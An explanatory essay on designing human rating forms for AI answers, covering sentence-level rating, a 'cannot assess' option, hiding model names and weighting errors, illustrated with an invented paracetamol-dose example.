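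Splitting an answer into smaller parts often raises agreement between raters. *LongEval* (2023) found this for the faithfulness of long summaries. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested it with six physicians, who rated 300 answers by doctors, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 to patients' medical questions. They judged some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with the full answer still visible.

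Agreement on correctness (Randolph's kappa) rose from 0.74 when raters judged whole answers to 0.90 when they judged individual sentences. Part of the rise may reflect how few sentences looked wrong. Randolph's kappa assumes a fixed level of chance agreement, regardless of how common each rating is, so when nearly every sentence is correct, raters who habitually choose "correct" will get a high kappa even if they cannot recognize an error.

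When physicians judged whole answers, the doctors' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness and GPT-4's averaged 0.92. When they judged one sentence at a time, the averages were 0.99 for the doctors and 0.98 for GPT-4. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had mistaken length for quality. If so, judging sentences separately reduced a style bias. But raters may also have marked the short answers down for omissions, which they could not do when judging a single sentence. The study had no independent gold labels to show which explanation is right.

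### A "cannot assess" option

Raters have to guess if they have no way to say that they can't tell. In the data from Niwa and colleagues, 559 of the 1,738 claims that could be true or false had the final label "not enough information." Of the claims that raters could settle, 21% were false. If the only options had been true and false, the measured share of false claims would have been 14% if raters had marked every undecided claim true, and 47% if they had marked every one false.

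Leaving out undecided claims can also mislead. A model may invent a detail so obscure that no page confirms or contradicts it, such as the exact minute of someone's birth. If many undecided claims are inventions, the true share of false claims is well above 21%. A developer should report how many claims raters left undecided along with the share they found false.

The form should also record why a rater couldn't decide. Niwa and colleagues used a separate label for statements that no evidence could settle, such as value judgments. A company might add another for questions outside the rater's expertise, so that a more qualified rater could take over.

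None of these studies compared the same form with and without the "cannot assess" option, so the case for including it rests on reasoning. Its main drawback is that raters can use it to avoid difficult work. Researchers could detect this by mixing in claims with known answers, without telling raters which ones they are, and checking whether some raters often choose "cannot assess" on claims that others settle easily.

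### Hidden model names

Hiding a model's name prevents its reputation from affecting the ratings. Freitag and colleagues hid the names of the translation systems and shuffled their order. Neither their study nor Chatbot Arena compared this design with one in which raters could see the names.

Better evidence comes from the experiments by Morabito and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, in which people's beliefs about the source changed their ratings. Hiding the source should remove that error.

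Hiding the model's name from raters takes almost no effort when they rate single answers, although frequent users may still recognize a model's style. It is less suitable when a company wants to know how customers will react to a product they know by name, because the company then needs to measure the effect of reputation too.

### Direct evidence and analogy

Of the design choices, giving raters access to sources has the most direct evidence of improving accuracy. In *CANDY*, people assisted by a language model judged claims more accurately when they could also search the web, and Jain and colleagues found a smaller gain from quoted evidence. Both studies scored people against known answers. Recording the source has not been tested this way, but it allows verdicts to be audited.

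Experiments show directly that raters' beliefs about the source of an answer bias their ratings, but not how much more valid the ratings become when the source's name is hidden. There is some evidence that error marking by experts is valid for translation, so the case for using it on chatbots rests partly on analogy. There is also evidence that raters agree more when they use anchored scales or rate individual sentences, and the higher scores for the doctors' short answers are a hint that rating sentences may reduce bias too. The direct evidence from Hosking and colleagues is discouraging for separate yes/no items that raters answer without checking anything.

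### A medical answer on two forms

In an invented example, a user with back pain asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. One answer is sympathetic and clear but gives the limit as 12. The usual limit is 8, and exceeding it can cause serious liver damage. A second answer gives the correct limit in a curt sentence. A third combines the first answer's warm wording with the correct limit.

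The first form has only an overall rating from 1 to 5. The second has separate items for how the answer feels to read, how its claims compare with a source, and what harm acting on it could cause. The average ratings might be as follows.

| | Warm, wrong dose | Curt, right dose | Warm, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-scale form:** overall rating | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| **Separate items:** how it feels to read | 4.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
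| What a source says | Contradicts the limit of 12 | Supports the limit of 8 | Supports the limit of 8 |
| What harm could follow | Serious liver damage | None identified | None identified |

On the single-scale form, most raters did not check the dose. Making the curt answer warmer raised its rating by 0.9 points, while correcting the dose in the warm answer raised its rating by only 0.1. Training on these ratings would reward a model strongly for sounding kind and hardly at all for getting the dose right.

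With separate items, a developer could subtract points from the score for how an answer feels: 4 for a false claim that could cause serious harm, or 1 for a harmless mistake. The warm answer with the wrong dose would then score 0.7, the curt answer 2.9, and the warm answer with the correct dose 4.7. Training would still reward warmth, but much less than correcting the dose.

The effect on training can be large. Suppose a model can give only the first two answers and gives the warm, wrong one 20% of the time. In the idealized training formula that Shapira and colleagues analyze, with β = 2, training on the single-scale ratings would raise this share to 55%, while training on the ratings from the separate items would lower it to 0.3%.

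This result depends on raters catching the error. If only 40% notice that the source contradicts the limit, the average penalty is 1.6 points. The warm, wrong answer then scores 3.1 and beats the curt, correct one again. With these numbers, at least 45% of raters have to catch the error for the correct answer to tie. Raters therefore need enough time and a usable source for the verification item, or the wrong answer could still score higher on the longer form.

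The order of the items would also need testing. A rater who has just learned that the dose is dangerous will probably like the answer less, so the form should record her first impression before she checks the facts. Alternatively, one group could rate the tone while another checks the facts. This would keep the tone from influencing the verdict if the checkers saw the claims in plain wording.

Rating forms may need separate items for the extent and likelihood of harm. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) merged the two into one criterion, partly to avoid an overly detailed form. This saves time, but a rare, fatal outcome and a common, mild one could get the same score.

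### The case against splitting

Rating more items takes more time. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 460 seconds on an answer when they rated six of its sentences, and 239 seconds when they rated it as a whole. They found rating sentences more mentally demanding but less frustrating. Tired raters may become careless, which would cancel some of the benefit of rating more items.

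In this study, rating three sentences per answer gave results similar to rating six, and cost about as much as rating whole answers. Checking only three is a sensible way to save money when estimating a model's average correctness, but it is much riskier when looking for a dangerous mistake. If one of an answer's six sentences gives the wrong dose, checking three at random will miss it half the time.

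Raters who judge parts separately can also miss errors in how the parts fit together. In the paracetamol example, "Take two tablets at a time" and "Wait at least four hours between doses" are both standard advice. A rater who checks each sentence against a source may pass both, but without a daily limit, someone who follows them around the clock will take 12 tablets a day. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) similarly argues that some translation errors are visible only alongside the surrounding sentences.

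Some properties, such as relevance, belong to the answer as a whole. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians' agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 when they rated whole answers to 0.32 when they rated individual sentences. A sentence can give necessary background without addressing the patient's question, so its relevance is unclear on its own.

Context can also mislead. Niwa and colleagues found that one AI checker labeled 54% of claims "supported" when given only the claim and the passage that settles it, but 93% when also given the date, the question and the full answer. The other three open models they tested shifted in the same direction. Nobody has run the same comparison on people, so it is unclear whether hiding the rest of an answer would make human fact-checking more accurate.

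Omissions are even harder to catch, because rating individual claims can't reveal a missing warning. An answer about paracetamol may be entirely true but fail to mention that many cold remedies also contain it. Bologna and colleagues asked physicians whether answers communicated risks, leaving them to decide which warnings were needed. The physicians agreed poorly with one another under either design, at 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on the scoring.

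The researchers suggest, but did not test, a checklist of risks as a remedy. A pharmacist could list the essential warnings for each question before seeing any answers, and raters would then check each answer for them. Writing the lists takes expert time, and an expert can also forget a warning. Raters should also score omissions separately. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* combined missing content with unnecessary content under "efficiency," so a missing warning and harmless padding could lower the same score.

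### Weighing the items afterward

When a rater gives a single overall rating, the rater decides how much each fault matters. If the rating is split into separate items, the developer makes that decision later, when combining the scores, and can at least publish the weights so that others can dispute them.

In the translation study, Freitag and colleagues counted a minor error as 1 point and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. With that weight, a translation with one major error scores better than one with seven minor errors, but it scores worse with a weight of 10, which the standard they adapted recommends. Which ranking is right depends on how much each kind of error harms readers, and the stability of a ranking does not show that.

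Counting all claims equally is also a choice of weights. Only 25% of the claims in the study by Niwa and colleagues directly answered the question, and most of the others were supplementary. An answer with ten true supplementary claims and a false main claim would be 91% accurate but still give the user the wrong answer. Niwa and colleagues had their raters mark which claims were central, and two other people's labels matched the originals for 96% of a sample. Developers can therefore probably weight claims by importance without adding much disagreement among raters.

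A stricter rule fails an answer if any claim is false. A pleasant tone then can't make up for a dangerous dose, but raters' mistakes add up. If they wrongly reject each true claim 5% of the time, independently, an entirely true answer with 11 claims has a 43% chance of failing. The rule is more practical if it applies only to claims that could cause serious harm. With three such claims, the chance of wrongly failing a true answer falls to 14%, and a second rater could check each rejection before it counts.
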